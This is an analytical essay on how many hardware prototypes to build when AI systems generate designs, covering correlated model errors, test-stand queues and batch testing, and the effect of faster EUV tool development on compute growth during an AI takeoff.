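That last figure best matches the situation of a hardware developer, who can test the prototypes and keep the one that works. It is less impressive than it looks, because all 15 models were wrong on about one question in 60. If their errors were independent and each model was right only half the time, that would happen on about one question in 33,000.

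In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. He cites earlier estimates of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

The 0.77 is not a sound estimate for hardware, although it happens to be close to the 0.75 in the example above. All three models are now old. The measure also counts bad luck as a shared error, since two forecasters who both give a coin toss a 50% chance will be wrong by the same amount whichever way it lands.

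### How similar the ideas are

Correlated errors would matter less if AI systems produced a wide range of designs. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. When a single model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

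*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that these scores exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same question score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a style. But the paper's data still show a strong concentration. When the researchers asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 81% of the answers compared it to a river. Without a matching set of human answers, we can't tell whether people would give much more varied answers.

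*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that separate sessions with a model draw on the same distribution of ideas, so the ideas they produce cluster even when the prompts differ. The paper compares this with design fixation, the tendency of human designers to copy features of examples they have seen.

*Exploring the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Generating Diverse Design Solutions* (2024) provides the most direct comparison for engineering. It compared 4,000 AI-generated solutions to five design problems, produced with eight combinations of settings and eight ways of prompting, with 100 solutions per problem from people recruited online. The human solutions were more diverse on all five problems, although for some problems there was no clear divide between the two groups. The models of 2024 were much weaker than current ones, and the solutions were written ideas rather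 than complete designs.

### How far this evidence applies to hardware

Engineers often install duplicate parts in case one wears out, which can work well because parts often wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this reasoning does not automatically apply to design faults. A prototype tests a design, so the software experiments are more relevant here than the record of duplicate parts. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system.

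The numbers from these experiments are harder to apply to hardware. The programs nearly always worked, and the researchers counted the rare cases in which programs failed together, whereas most prototypes of a new machine may fail outright. Hardware prototypes also share materials, suppliers and test rigs, which could make their failures more dependent on one another than software failures are. Errors in workmanship make failures less dependent, because a badly aligned mirror in one prototype needn't affect the next.

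Similar descriptions don't prove that designs will fail together. Two light sources might be nearly identical except for the seal that determines whether they work. Very different light sources might also fail together because they use the same seal.

The antibody designs described in the previous section provide better physical evidence, because their failures clustered on certain targets. The shared-assumption model fits their 16% hit rate if the AI model's approach suited half of the targets, with 32% of designs working for those targets and none for the rest. Ten designs per target would then have produced at least one success for 49% of targets, and a thousand would have done so for 50%. The true success rates probably varied more gradually across targets.

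None of these studies measures how strongly the real performance of rival AI-designed machines is correlated, and a developer with a few prototypes could not measure it well. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that even for software, which is cheap to run, experiments cannot justify assuming that different versions fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high. Hardware developers will have to judge dependence mainly by listing what their designs share.

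### Ways to make designs fail separately

Each of the usual remedies deals with only some of the sources:

| Change | What it makes less dependent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for different ideas | Repeated ideas from one AI model | Possibly weaker ideas |
| Use different AI models | Habits of one model, but only part of the training data | Some designs come from a weaker model |
| Use a second simulator | Simulator errors | More simulation, and building the second simulator |
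| Require a different physical principle | Materials, parts and many technical assumptions | Less mature designs, and new equipment |
| Write a second specification | Omissions and misreadings | Designs may meet different needs |
| Use another supplier or material | Faulty parts and delays | A worse or more expensive part |
| Test on a second rig | Measurement errors | Another rig, or time at another laboratory |

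Changing the prompt is the cheapest way to get more varied designs. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how an early idea can anchor the rest of a list. If a model's first idea for a fitness product tracks the user's progress, later ones may do so too. The paper suggests having the model plan a range of ideas before elaborating any of them. It also discusses giving the model different personas, but notes that a persona can cause fixation of its own.

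The measured effects of prompting are modest. Schaeffer and colleagues found that their strongest prompts cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of different ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, though that increase could be due to chance, and they did not measure whether quality fell. *IDEAFix* (2026) also found that some prompts made ideas more novel, but that different models still produced very similar output. Prompting also leaves the simulator, materials and test rig unchanged.

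Switching between AI models reduces shared failures more, but perhaps not by much. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs that had each failed at least one test. They found that 65% of pairs from the same agent system failed exactly the same tests, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems. Since accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, a developer who wants very different errors may have to accept a less accurate model.

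Trammell expects this to change. He agrees that copies of today's models have highly correlated biases, but thinks developers could eventually train AI teams to be more diverse than human ones. This is plausible because neural networks are easier to retrain than people, but it is still a prediction.

A second simulator helps if its errors have different causes from the first one's. Suppose two simulators each have an accuracy, r, of 0.7. If their errors are independent, averaging their scores raises r to 0.81. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, averaging raises r to only 0.72. Two programs that use the same wrong material data may therefore be hardly better than one.

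Using two separate simulators is more useful against errors that affect few designs. If each simulator badly overrates one design in 1,000, and for unrelated reasons, both will overrate the same design only about once in a million. A developer who requires a high score from both can then search 10,000 designs with little risk of choosing one that both badly overrate. This stricter test will also reject some good designs.

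A second specification needs an independent author. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment that used specifications in three languages, all written by one person. They considered these independent only in form. Asking one AI model to write three specifications could have the same weakness.

According to Knight and Leveson, hardware designers look for ways several parts could fail together and change the designs to prevent those failures, rather than relying on independently generated designs to eliminate common faults. An AI system could help by listing the materials, suppliers and assumptions behind each design, which would cost almost nothing compared with a prototype.

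### Why a less promising branch can be worth more

Designs share the fewest technical failures when they use different physical principles. An EUV source that used an electron accelerator instead of a laser and tin droplets could not fail because of tin debris or badly timed droplets. It would still be built to the same specification as the laser design, and it might need the same mirrors.

The atomic bomb programme spread its risk across different methods. The centrifuges failed, but gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation still produced the material for the Hiroshima bomb. According to Scherer, the programme also supported two bomb designs until the end of the war, a gun design that used uranium and an implosion design that used plutonium. These branches were not fully independent, since they all relied on the same nuclear physics.

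A design based on a different principle often has a lower chance of success, because engineers usually start with the approach they think is best, but it can still be worth building. Suppose a developer has already decided to build seven close variants that share the 70% assumption. There is a 37% chance that all seven fail. An eighth variant would cost $20 million and add $19 million of expected value. A branch on an unrelated principle would add $366 million multiplied by its success chance, so it would cover the same cost with a success chance of only 5.5%, compared with 20% for each close variant.

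Developing a second approach can also be worthwhile. If its prototypes also have a 20% chance of success and depend on a separate assumption that has a 70% chance of holding, the developer should build five prototypes of each approach. The chance of at least one success is then 81%, compared with 68% for ten prototypes of the first approach. The expected gain rises from $494 million to $615 million, so the developer could spend up to $121 million on the new tools and knowledge that the second approach requires. If the second approach's prototypes were only half as likely to succeed, the developer could still spend up to $41 million on developing it.

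When better performance keeps adding value, we can calculate how much average value to give up for variety. With σ at $128 million and prototypes at $20 million each, the developer would build two designs if they are close variants with ρ at 0.75, or four if they are independent. The four independent designs are better as long as making them different lowers their average value by less than about $56 million, or 0.44σ. Prompting a model to put originality above everything else could easily lower it by more than that. Keeping the most promising design and adding a few different ones would lower it less.

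### When close variants are useful

Close variants make sense once engineers are confident in the shared assumption. If that assumption has a 98% chance of holding, ten variants have an 88% chance of producing a success, almost the same as ten independent designs, and the best number to build is still 11. ASML's engineers had that confidence when they raised the power of their light source from 200 to 250 watts, so small adjustments were more useful than switching to another kind of source.

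The stent that Starostina and colleagues asked an AI agent to redesign is another good case for tuning. From its third design onwards, the agent usually built the geometry from two or three basic shapes that took only 27 to 40 numbers to describe. Tosca had stalled on the original stent but did well at improving the agent's first redesign. A developer could use an AI agent to find a new structure and an ordinary optimiser to refine it.

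All of those designs depended on the same geometric description and the same main simulation, which covered only the stent's expansion. One design's favorable result in the fuller simulation does not show that other variants would pass. A developer should check what the main simulation leaves out before building many of them.

Close variants also make it easier to find the cause of a difference in performance. If two equally well-built light sources differ only in the timing of the pre-pulse, engineers can attribute a large difference in power to that timing. If the sources also have different lasers, vessels and mirrors, they cannot tell which change mattered. Even an exact copy can be worth building when a promising prototype fails, because if the copy works, the fault was probably in the first machine's parts or assembly rather than in the design.

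## Test capacity and learning between rounds

Developers learn little from a prototype until they test it. Building ten prototypes at the same time saves time only if developers can also test them at the same time, which requires floor space, instruments and trained people. The length of a test also affects how soon developers can use its results to improve the next designs.

### From delivery to a result

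High NA machines are the newest EUV tools. They gather light over a wider range of angles than standard EUV machines, can print features about 40% smaller, and cost about twice as much, according to Reuters' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*. ASML delivered the first one to Intel's research site in Oregon in December 2023, and engineers finished assembling it just under five months later, according to All About Industries' *High-NA-EUV facility set up in 5 months*. Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever* put the job at about six months for 250 engineers.

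Once the machine was complete, Intel began calibrating it. An early milestone is "first light", when the machine exposes the light-sensitive coating on a wafer. According to Tom's Hardware, this confirms that the source, mirrors and optics work and are aligned. Calibration can take weeks to months.

Intel was shipping processors made partly with High NA by July 2026, about two and a half years after that first delivery, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). During that time Intel also installed an improved second model and fitted the technology into its manufacturing process, so testing a prototype alone should take less time. But ASML had kept the working light source from its older machines, and a prototype with a new source would probably have been harder to start up.

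Reliability takes longest to establish. By September 2026, customers had ten High NA machines running and the fleet had exposed 1.35 million wafers, according to UDN's *ASML High NA EUV 走向量產 已有4家客戶完成裝機* (2026). A single machine would take almost 14 months of non-stop running to expose that many at 135 wafers an hour, the rate ASML reports from acceptance tests. The machines were available 84% of the time, and ASML was aiming for 93%.

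Testing identical copies at the same time can speed up some of this work. Ten machines that each run for a month will have about as many random breakdowns as one machine that runs for ten months, but they can't show what wears out after the first month.

Wear tests on the collector, the mirror that gathers light from the plasma, have the same problem. *Challenge of high power LPP-EUV source with long collector mirror lifetime* (Mizoguchi, Nakarai et al., 2019) reports that a collector lost less than 0.4% of its reflectivity per billion pulses over a run of 30 billion. ASML's current sources hit 60,000 droplets a second, according to Bits&Chips, and at that rate 30 billion pulses take almost six days nonstop.

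Better mirrors take longer to test. Suppose an instrument can detect a 1% loss of reflectivity. At 60,000 pulses a second, a mirror that loses 0.4% per billion pulses reaches that point in about 12 hours, but a mirror that lasts ten times as long takes almost five days. ASML's 1,000-watt source shortens the test by raising the droplet rate to 100,000 a second. However, more droplets can mean more debris, and Tom's Hardware expects the source to need a new debris collector, so the faster test would no longer measure the same wear.

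### Waiting for a test stand

A test stand is the bench, vacuum system, power supply and instruments that engineers need to run a prototype. Suppose that several projects share one stand. Prototypes arrive at random and occupy it for an average of one month each, but some tests take much longer than others. If the stand is busy for a fraction u of the time, the standard formula for such a queue gives an average wait of

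u/(1 − u) months

before a test begins. One more prototype also delays those behind it, by a combined average of

u/(1 − u)² months.

| Share of time the stand is busy | Average wait for a test | Total delay that one more prototype causes for others |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 month | 2 months |
| 80% | 4 months | 20 months |
| 90% | 9 months | 90 months |
| 95% | 19 months | 380 months |

Even if a test stand is idle one day in five, adding one more prototype would cause a total of 20 months of delay, spread over all the prototypes that arrive before the queue next empties. If each month cost the delayed project $1 million, the delay would cost as much as the $20 million prototype itself. In the pass/fail example, raising the full cost of a prototype to $40 million lowers the best number of prototypes from 11 to 8.

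A second test stand would cut the average wait from four months to about six days. A developer whose stand has a long queue should therefore consider buying another before building more variants.

Prototypes from the same round lengthen the queue because they arrive together. Suppose a developer builds all 11 prototypes from the pass/fail example and has one test stand, on which each test takes a month. If each prototype has a 20% chance of success, the developer will need fewer than five tests on average to find one that succeeds or rule out all 11. If the workshop can build one prototype while the previous one is being tested, the developer could build them one at a time, finish just as soon, and leave about half of them unbuilt on average. Later prototypes could also benefit from the results of earlier tests.

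Long diagnoses also lengthen the waits. Suppose nine tests in ten take half a month, and one in ten takes five and a half months because of a puzzling fault. The average test still takes a month, but if the test stand is in use 80% of the time, the average wait rises from 4 months to 6.5. If an AI system could shorten the puzzling tests to two and a half months, the average wait would fall to about three weeks. Together, the other prototypes would save more time than the faulty one. Engineers could get part of this benefit by moving a faulty prototype off the stand while they study the data.

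Software companies face similar queues when they test code changes. *Accelerating Continuous Integration with Parallel Batch Testing* (2023) reports that each delay compounds across the queue, and that testing changes in groups of four gave equally fast feedback with up to 72% fewer machines. Hardware developers can also group some tests, for example by exposing several coating samples in one chamber, but they can't do this when the equipment holds only one item, such as a stand made for a single light source.

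### What AI can speed up

AI could do much of the mental work in evaluation, but it cannot directly shorten the physical steps:

| Stage | What AI could speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Planning the order of work | Lifting, connecting and aligning parts, pumping out air |
| Calibration | Choosing the next setting to try | Making the change and letting the machine settle |
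| Test running | Planning runs, operating the stand at night | Pulses, operating hours, wafer processing |
| Measurement | Reading images and sensor data | Time on the instruments |
| Diagnosis | Listing causes and choosing a run that separates them | Carrying out that run |

An AI system could save research and development teams a lot of time by taking over much of their analysis. Loch and colleagues cite a 1977 study by Allen in which such teams spent an average of 77% of their time on experimentation and analysis. That figure doesn't separate analysis from experiments, and it predates today's software by decades.

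Better planning could make use of idle time. A pilot EUV light source described by Mizoguchi, Nakarai and colleagues (2017) was available 64% of the time and idle for another 25%. They thought 89% availability, the sum of the two, was achievable. If the source was idle because it was waiting for people or decisions, an AI system that planned and ran tests could use those hours without anyone building another test stand.

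AI can also shorten physical work by helping engineers design machines that are easier to test and repair. ASML used a modular vessel in the light source of a machine it introduced around 2019, so that technicians could replace the collector in under eight hours. With a similar vessel in a prototype, engineers could test several collectors in a week. An AI system might also detect early that a test can no longer succeed and stop it.

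Wafer processing is harder to speed up. Customers on the TSMC production run mentioned earlier wait four months between submitting final designs and receiving chips. Even if an AI system finished a design in an hour and analysed the chips in another hour, the round would still include that four-month wait.

### Testing candidates in batches

A developer with enough stands could test every candidate at once, but might pay for tests that earlier results would have made unnecessary. Loch and colleagues model this tradeoff. A developer has N candidates, one of which is the best, and a test shows for certain whether a candidate is that one. Each test costs c, and each round causes a delay that costs d. The developer tests a batch, stops if it contains the best candidate, and otherwise tests the next batch.

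The developer should test the most likely candidates first. If all are equally likely, each batch should be smaller than the one before by about d/c, where d is the cost of a round of delay and c is the cost of a test. Suppose the first batch has 8 of 20 candidates and the second has 6. Moving one candidate from the second batch to the first wastes a test if the best candidate is among the original 8. If the moved candidate is the best one, the move saves a round of delay and the other five tests in the second batch. Earlier batches should therefore be larger when delay is expensive, and batches should be closer in size when tests are expensive.

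The number of batches is the whole-number part of

1/2 + √(1/4 + 2cN/d),

with a minimum of one and a maximum of N. The last of these batches is sometimes empty.

With 20 equally likely candidates and tests that cost $5 million each, the best plans are:

| Cost of one round of delay | Batches | Expected tests | Expected rounds | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20 | 20 | 1 | $200 million |
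| $50 million | 15, 5 | 16.3 | 1.25 | $144 million |
| $20 million | 11, 6, 3 | 14.2 | 1.6 | $103 million |
| $10 million | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 13 | 2 | $85 million |
| $5 million | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 12.3 | 2.5 | $74 million |

If each round of delay costs $10 million, the developer always pays for a first batch of 8 tests. A second batch is needed 60% of the time, a third 30% and a fourth 10%, for an average of 13 tests over two rounds. Testing all 20 designs at once would cost $110 million, and testing them one at a time would cost an average of $158 million. Testing one at a time is best only if a round of delay costs well under $1 million.

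AI that speeds up analysis and redesign shortens each round of testing, so a round of delay costs less. Suppose a developer has 20 candidates, delay costs $10 million a month, and a round takes ten months. The developer should then test all 20 at once. If analysis and redesign take up half of each round and AI makes them almost instant, a round takes five months and its delay costs $50 million instead of $100 million. The developer should now test 15 and hold back 5. But if delay also became twice as expensive, at $20 million a month, a round of delay would cost $100 million again, and the developer should test all 20 at once.

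AI may also reduce the cost of a test. Batch size depends on the ratio d/c, so batches grow if tests become cheaper faster than rounds become shorter. Cheaper tests led drug companies to use larger batches, as described earlier. Carmakers' new prototyping tools, by contrast, cut the time for a test to almost nothing, which favours what Loch and colleagues call a "fast-sequential" approach. This approach can reduce both total time and total cost, because the developer wastes fewer prototypes and hardly waits between them.

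A longer list of candidates does not by itself help in this model. If an AI system proposed 80 equally plausible candidates instead of 20, and still only one was right, the expected cost at $100 million a round would rise from $200 million to about $442 million. More candidates are useful only if the best design among them is better than the best on the shorter list, or if the developer can rule most of them out cheaply.

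The model also assumes enough stands to test a whole batch at once. With only four stands, the developer would have to test a batch of eight in two groups of four, and might as well look at the first four results before starting the next tests.

### When a failed round improves the next one

In the model, a failed test only rules out one candidate. In practice, engineers can also learn from a failure how to improve the next design, as ASML did from data on its stalled light source. This strengthens the case for waiting for results before building more prototypes.

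The pass/fail formula can take this into account. Let W be the expected gain from carrying on to a second round after the first one fails, including the cost of delay. A success in the first round then adds only V − W, because a failure no longer means losing everything. The developer should build the nth prototype of the first round as long as

(V − W) × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) ≥ c.

Suppose again that success is worth $1 billion, each prototype costs $20 million and first-round prototypes have a 20% chance of success. The best number to build in the first round is:

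| Cost of delay before a second round | If the second round's designs also have a 20% chance | If redesign raises their chance to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| No second round possible | 11 | 11 |
| $300 million | 9 | 7 |
| $100 million | 7 | 5 |
| Nothing | 6 | 3 |

When each prototype's chance of success rises to 40% and delay costs $100 million, a second round of six prototypes has an expected gain of $733 million. The first round should therefore have only five. This plan has an expected gain of $813 million, compared with $757 million for a developer who builds 11 in the first round and starts a second only if they all fail.

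AI might plausibly speed up redesign (further down the table) and improve diagnosis (further right), and both changes favour fewer prototypes in the first round. If each month of delay costs $20 million, shortening a round from 15 months to 5 lowers the cost of waiting from $300 million to $100 million. With good diagnosis, the best number of prototypes for the first round then falls from seven to five, and the expected total over both rounds falls from about eight to seven.

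A project with fast rounds can still use many prototypes in total, as LEAP 71 did with its rocket engines, but it needs only a few ready at once.

### What one test reveals about other designs

When designs are similar, a developer who tests one also learns about the others. Suppose, as in the earlier example of close variants, that the quality of each design has a standard deviation of $128 million and the correlation between any two is 0.75. If the first prototype turns out to be worth $128 million less than expected, the developer should lower the estimate for every other design by $96 million, which may be enough to justify cancelling them.

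Erat and Kavadias (2008), in *Sequential Testing of Product Designs*, work out when a developer should stop testing a family of designs. The developer should continue only if the results so far fall between two thresholds. Very poor results suggest that the whole family is poor, and very good ones suggest that another test is unlikely to find anything better. They find that the best plan is to explore first, to learn about the family as a whole, and then look for a design that is good enough.

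Shared failures therefore make it more attractive to build one prototype first. In the earlier example, seven prototypes relied on a coating that had a 70% chance of surviving the plasma, and the expected gain was $494 million. The developer could instead build one. If it failed, engineers would work out whether the coating was to blame, then abandon the approach if it was and build eight more if it wasn't. The expected gain would be $566 million minus half the cost of the delay, because there is a 50% chance of needing the second round. Building one first is better if the delay costs less than about $145 million.

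This works only if the engineers can tell why the prototype failed. Loch and colleagues illustrate the point with an example from Herbert Simon, a pioneer in the study of decision-making. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. Opening it by trying combinations blindly takes an average of about 50 billion billion attempts. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches the right setting, about 500 attempts are enough.

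Sensors inside a prototype can show engineers which part is at fault. If a light source is weak, for example, the sensors might show that the pre-pulse works but the main pulse arrives late, so engineers can keep the pre-pulse and change only the main pulse. Without sensors, the fault could be in almost any part. AI can't recover information that nobody recorded, so fitting more sensors may be a better use of money than building another variant.

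Testing subsystems separately helps for the same reason. With three versions of each of four subsystems, a developer can test every version in 12 tests. If the subsystems interact so strongly that they can only be judged in the complete machine, there are 81 combinations. Most real machines are somewhere in between. Loch and colleagues warn that separate testing loses much of its benefit if even one important function depends on every part.

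Engineers also learn more from a failure when they understand the problem well. They can work out from each result which direction to try next if performance improves steadily as they approach the best design, but not if every design except one fails. Loch and colleagues suggest that this is why developers of well-understood products tend to test in sequence, while researchers looking for an Alzheimer's drug start with large batches. An AI system that models the physics better could learn more from each failure, which would favour smaller rounds.

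### When tests give the wrong answer

Physical tests can also mislead. Suppose that each of 20 candidates has a 5% chance of being the best, and that a test gives the right answer 80% of the time. A positive result raises a candidate's chance only to 17%. A second positive result raises it to 46%, and a third to 77%, if the errors are independent. A badly calibrated power meter gives the same wrong answer each time.

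Noise in tests could favour either parallel or sequential testing. A noisy test provides less information for the same money, which is a reason to buy fewer tests in each round. But developers also need more rounds of noisy tests before they can be confident, which is a reason to run more tests in each round if rounds are slow. Loch and colleagues concluded in a 1999 working paper that imperfect tests make parallel testing more attractive, but in the 2001 journal version they concluded that imperfect tests make it less attractive. The later conclusion is more credible because the proof in the working paper also implies that the best number of parallel tests falls as tests become less accurate.

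Thomke and Bell (2001), in *Sequential Testing in Product Development*, look at how often to test a single project as it develops. In the simplest form of their model, the best number of tests is

√(avoidable cost / cost of a test),

where the avoidable cost is what the developer could save by finding problems earlier. One way to get this result is to assume that n evenly spaced tests reduce the avoidable cost to 1/n of its original size. The developer then wants the lowest total of that remaining cost and the cost of the n tests, and the total is lowest when the two are equal.

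If late discoveries would add $500 million to the cost of a project and each test costs $5 million, the developer should run ten tests. If the price of a test fell to $1.25 million, the best number would double to 20. But if tests still cost $5 million and AI made late redesigns easy enough to cut the $500 million to $125 million, the best number would drop to five. Cheap redesign can therefore reduce the number of tests worth running, even within a single branch.

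Thomke and Bell also compare a few accurate tests with many rough ones. If each test is a more refined version of the one before, the developer should spend the money on a few accurate tests. If the tests find different problems, many rough tests may be better. For example, a developer could run cheap, separate checks on a light source for vacuum leaks, droplet timing and laser alignment, but three rough endurance runs might reveal less than one accurate one.

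Noise also complicates the final choice. *Optimal Prototyping with Noisy Measurements* showed that the prototype with the best reading may not be the one to choose.

The design with the highest reading may not be the best choice when some readings are more reliable than others. Suppose engineers expect a type of light source to deliver 200 watts on average, with a standard deviation of 30 watts. Source A reads 260 watts in a quick test whose error also has a standard deviation of 30 watts. Source B reads 250 watts in a longer test whose error has a standard deviation of 5 watts. The best estimate for A is 230 watts, halfway between the expected 200 watts and the reading. The best estimate for B is about 249 watts, so the developer should choose B.

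There is still about a one-in-five chance that A is the better source. A long test of A would settle the question, but on average it would raise the power of the chosen source by only about 2 watts. Whether that is worth the time on the stand depends on how much the developer values an extra watt and how many other prototypes are waiting to be tested.

The calculation is harder when the developer doesn't know how widely the designs vary, which is normal for a new kind of machine. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where each option has one reading with a known error but the distribution of the true values is unknown. Developers of light sources would have to estimate that distribution from simulations and earlier machines, and a poor estimate could change which prototype they choose.

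*Optimal Prototyping on Experimentation Platforms* (Bhaskaran and Erat, 2023) finds that developers should pay for the most precise measurements when they are moderately uncertain about their designs. This makes sense because the choice matters little if the designs hardly differ, and even a rough test will usually find the best one if they differ enormously. However, when a client's uncertainty rises from moderate to high, a profit-maximising outside laboratory should offer less precise evaluations and charge more for them. A developer who rents test capacity should therefore specify the accuracy in the contract.

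## Effects on compute growth during an AI takeoff

During an AI takeoff, AI speeds up the research and production that lead to better AI. AI systems run on chips, so a better chipmaking tool could increase the supply of computing power (compute), which could then support more AI research. Getting a light source to work earlier might therefore be worth much more than the machines it helps to sell. But a prototype doesn't make any chips for customers, and several slow steps must follow a successful test before a data centre is working.

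### From a working prototype to more chips

Once a prototype works, the developer has to turn it into a tool that chipmakers trust and then produce it in quantity. Chipmakers also need factories with enough clean-room space and electricity to run the tool before they can process the extra wafers and sell the chips.

High NA shows how long this can take. Its development began more than ten years ago, according to *ASML Holding NV* (2026), a transcript of the company's October results interview. ASML shipped the first machine in 2023. Intel already makes chips with it, but Samsung and SK Hynix plan to use it in production only from 2028 and TSMC from 2030, about seven years after the first delivery, according to Reuters' *Analysis-ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*.

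Some of that time went into qualification, in which a chipmaker proves it can make saleable products with the new tool. Intel qualified some chip layers on both High NA and the older machines, and ASML says the yield, or share of working chips, was the same on both. Some of the delay was commercial. TSMC had questioned whether High NA was worth $400 million a machine, and chipmakers spent years checking whether stacking chips or packaging them differently would reduce the need for it. More prototypes would not have settled those questions, although a cheaper machine might have.

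Extra prototypes mainly shorten the first step, the search for a design that works. They may also help during qualification if engineers need an alternative to an unreliable subsystem. After chipmakers have accepted the tool, another variant built for the same goal adds nothing to chip output. Output then depends on how many machines ASML and its suppliers can build and how many the factories can use.

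A developer can still speed up those later steps by prototyping other equipment, such as a faster machine for polishing mirrors. Measuring equipment matters too. ASML's new YieldStar, which checks whether the layers of a chip line up, is 60% more productive than the previous model. The company's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that without such improvements the supply of measuring machines would also become a problem.

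Upgrading machines already in factories avoids most of the production step. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, says in a results interview (ASML, 2026) that much of the company's upgrade business is software, which takes little machine time to install. An AI system that found a better way to control the laser could therefore affect chip output long before one that designed a new laser. Engineers would still have to test the software on a real machine, but they might not need to build one.

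### How fast the supply of tools is growing

ASML (2026) expects to have capacity to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It plans to add 30% in 2027 and is investigating another 30% in 2028, which would raise annual capacity to about 85 and then 110. The growth figure in Jacobs's *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year* implies that ASML made about 44 in 2025.

The new machines will also be faster on average. Dassen told analysts that the 30% increase in machines for 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity than this year's machines, because ASML will sell more of its faster models, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Each new machine will therefore add about 12% more capacity on average. These figures cover only each year's new machines, so the total capacity of machines in factories will grow more slowly.

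By October, Fouquet was saying that two 30% increases would not meet demand and that ASML had to find more capacity, especially from 2028. Some customers already wanted to order machines for 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

AI developers have increased their compute much faster than ASML has increased its output. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, cites an Epoch AI estimate that "effective compute" had been growing tenfold a year. This figure doesn't measure growth in chip supply, because it also counts more efficient software and because developers can buy more chips without the industry producing more.

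Compute can keep growing for a while even if few new chipmaking tools arrive, because chipmakers can shift wafers from phones and other products to AI chips. If AI chips used a fifth of all advanced wafers, for example, they could use at most five times as many before the industry had to expand. After that, more compute would have to come from better software, better chips or more wafers. A successful new chipmaking tool would then be worth more than it is today.

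### What a year's earlier arrival would add

ASML's 1,000-watt light source is an example of how much compute a successful prototype might add. It could raise output from about 220 wafers an hour to more than 330. But in 2027 ASML will introduce a model that exposes 260 an hour, so by the time the new source is ready, its advantage over other new machines will be closer to 70 wafers an hour than 110.

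Suppose that chip factories have 500 EUV machines that each expose 220 wafers an hour, and that ASML adds 110 machines a year that expose 260. Suppose also that lithography alone limits chip output, that each wafer provides the same amount of compute, and that the stock of AI compute doubles every year. The size of the fleet and the doubling time are invented. The table shows what happens in one year if an improvement reaches factories at the start of it instead of at the end:

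| What arrives a year earlier | Extra wafers exposed per hour | Increase in that year's chip output | Increase in the stock of compute at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better source, in new machines only | 7,700 | 6% | 3% |
| 30% more new machines, without the better source | 8,580 | 6% | 3% |
| Both | 18,590 | 13% | 7% |
| The better source, in new and existing machines | 62,700 | 45% | 23% |

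If only new machines have the better source, getting it a year earlier adds 3% to the stock of compute. At a doubling time of one year, that is about two weeks of growth. The effect is small because most machines in factories are old. Building 30% more machines would add about as much compute, so a developer who could speed up production should value doing so as highly as the better source.

The scenario in the last row is equivalent to three and a half months of growth, but it is unrealistic because nobody could refit 500 machines overnight, and ASML has said the scanner needs changes to withstand the higher power. Still, it suggests that developers should prefer designs that fit into existing machines, even if those designs perform slightly worse.

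These results assume that factories can use every extra wafer exposure. In practice they would also need more machines for the other steps, such as etching, and Jacobs notes that customers still have to build clean rooms and secure enough power. Earlier arrival adds no compute until the factories are ready.

High NA increases compute differently, by printing finer features that let chipmakers fit more circuitry on each wafer or print it in fewer steps. The calculation would be similar for an improvement in compute per wafer, but the gain would arrive only with chips designed to use the smaller features.

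This example also lets us estimate the cost of delay. The 7,700 extra wafers an hour equal the output of about 30 more machines of the older type. Reuters gives the price of a standard machine as $200 million, so 30 would cost $6 billion, or $500 million for each month that the source arrives earlier. The real value may be higher, since customers are queueing for machines at that price, but it would be much lower if factories lacked space.

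ASML would not receive all of that value. It has agreed on higher prices with its main customers, based on what the machines are worth to them, but Dassen does not expect the full effect until 2028. A company that keeps only a small part of the benefit will build fewer prototypes than would be best for everyone.

### How urgency changes the best number

If a takeoff made success ten times as valuable, the number of prototypes worth building would increase less than tenfold. In the pass/fail example, the best number rises only from 11 to 21, because little risk remains after the first 11.

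A takeoff increases the best number of prototypes much more if chipmakers can use every improvement in performance. If a takeoff made each extra watt worth ten times as much, the spread in the designs' value would also be ten times as wide. Under the Gumbel rule, the best number would then rise from 5 to 50 at the same cost per prototype.

But building more prototypes at once can save only a limited amount of time. Suppose each prototype has a 20% chance of success, and the developer keeps starting new rounds until one succeeds. If n branches run in parallel, the expected time is

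length of a round / [1 − 0.8^n].

| Branches in each round | Expected time with 12-month rounds | Expected time with 6-month rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 months | 30 months |
| 2 | 33 months | 17 months |
| 5 | 18 months | 9 months |
| 10 | 13 months | 7 months |
| 20 | 12 months | 6 months |

Going from one branch to five saves three and a half years, but going from ten to 20 saves less than six weeks. If a round takes 12 months, no number of branches can bring the time below 12 months. Four branches in six-month rounds would need about ten months, so they would be faster than even a thousand branches in 12-month rounds.

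The table assumes that prototypes fail independently and that later rounds are no more likely to succeed than the first. If all the designs share a fatal flaw, more rounds won't help until someone finds the flaw. If engineers learn from failures, a developer with few branches will finish sooner than the table suggests.

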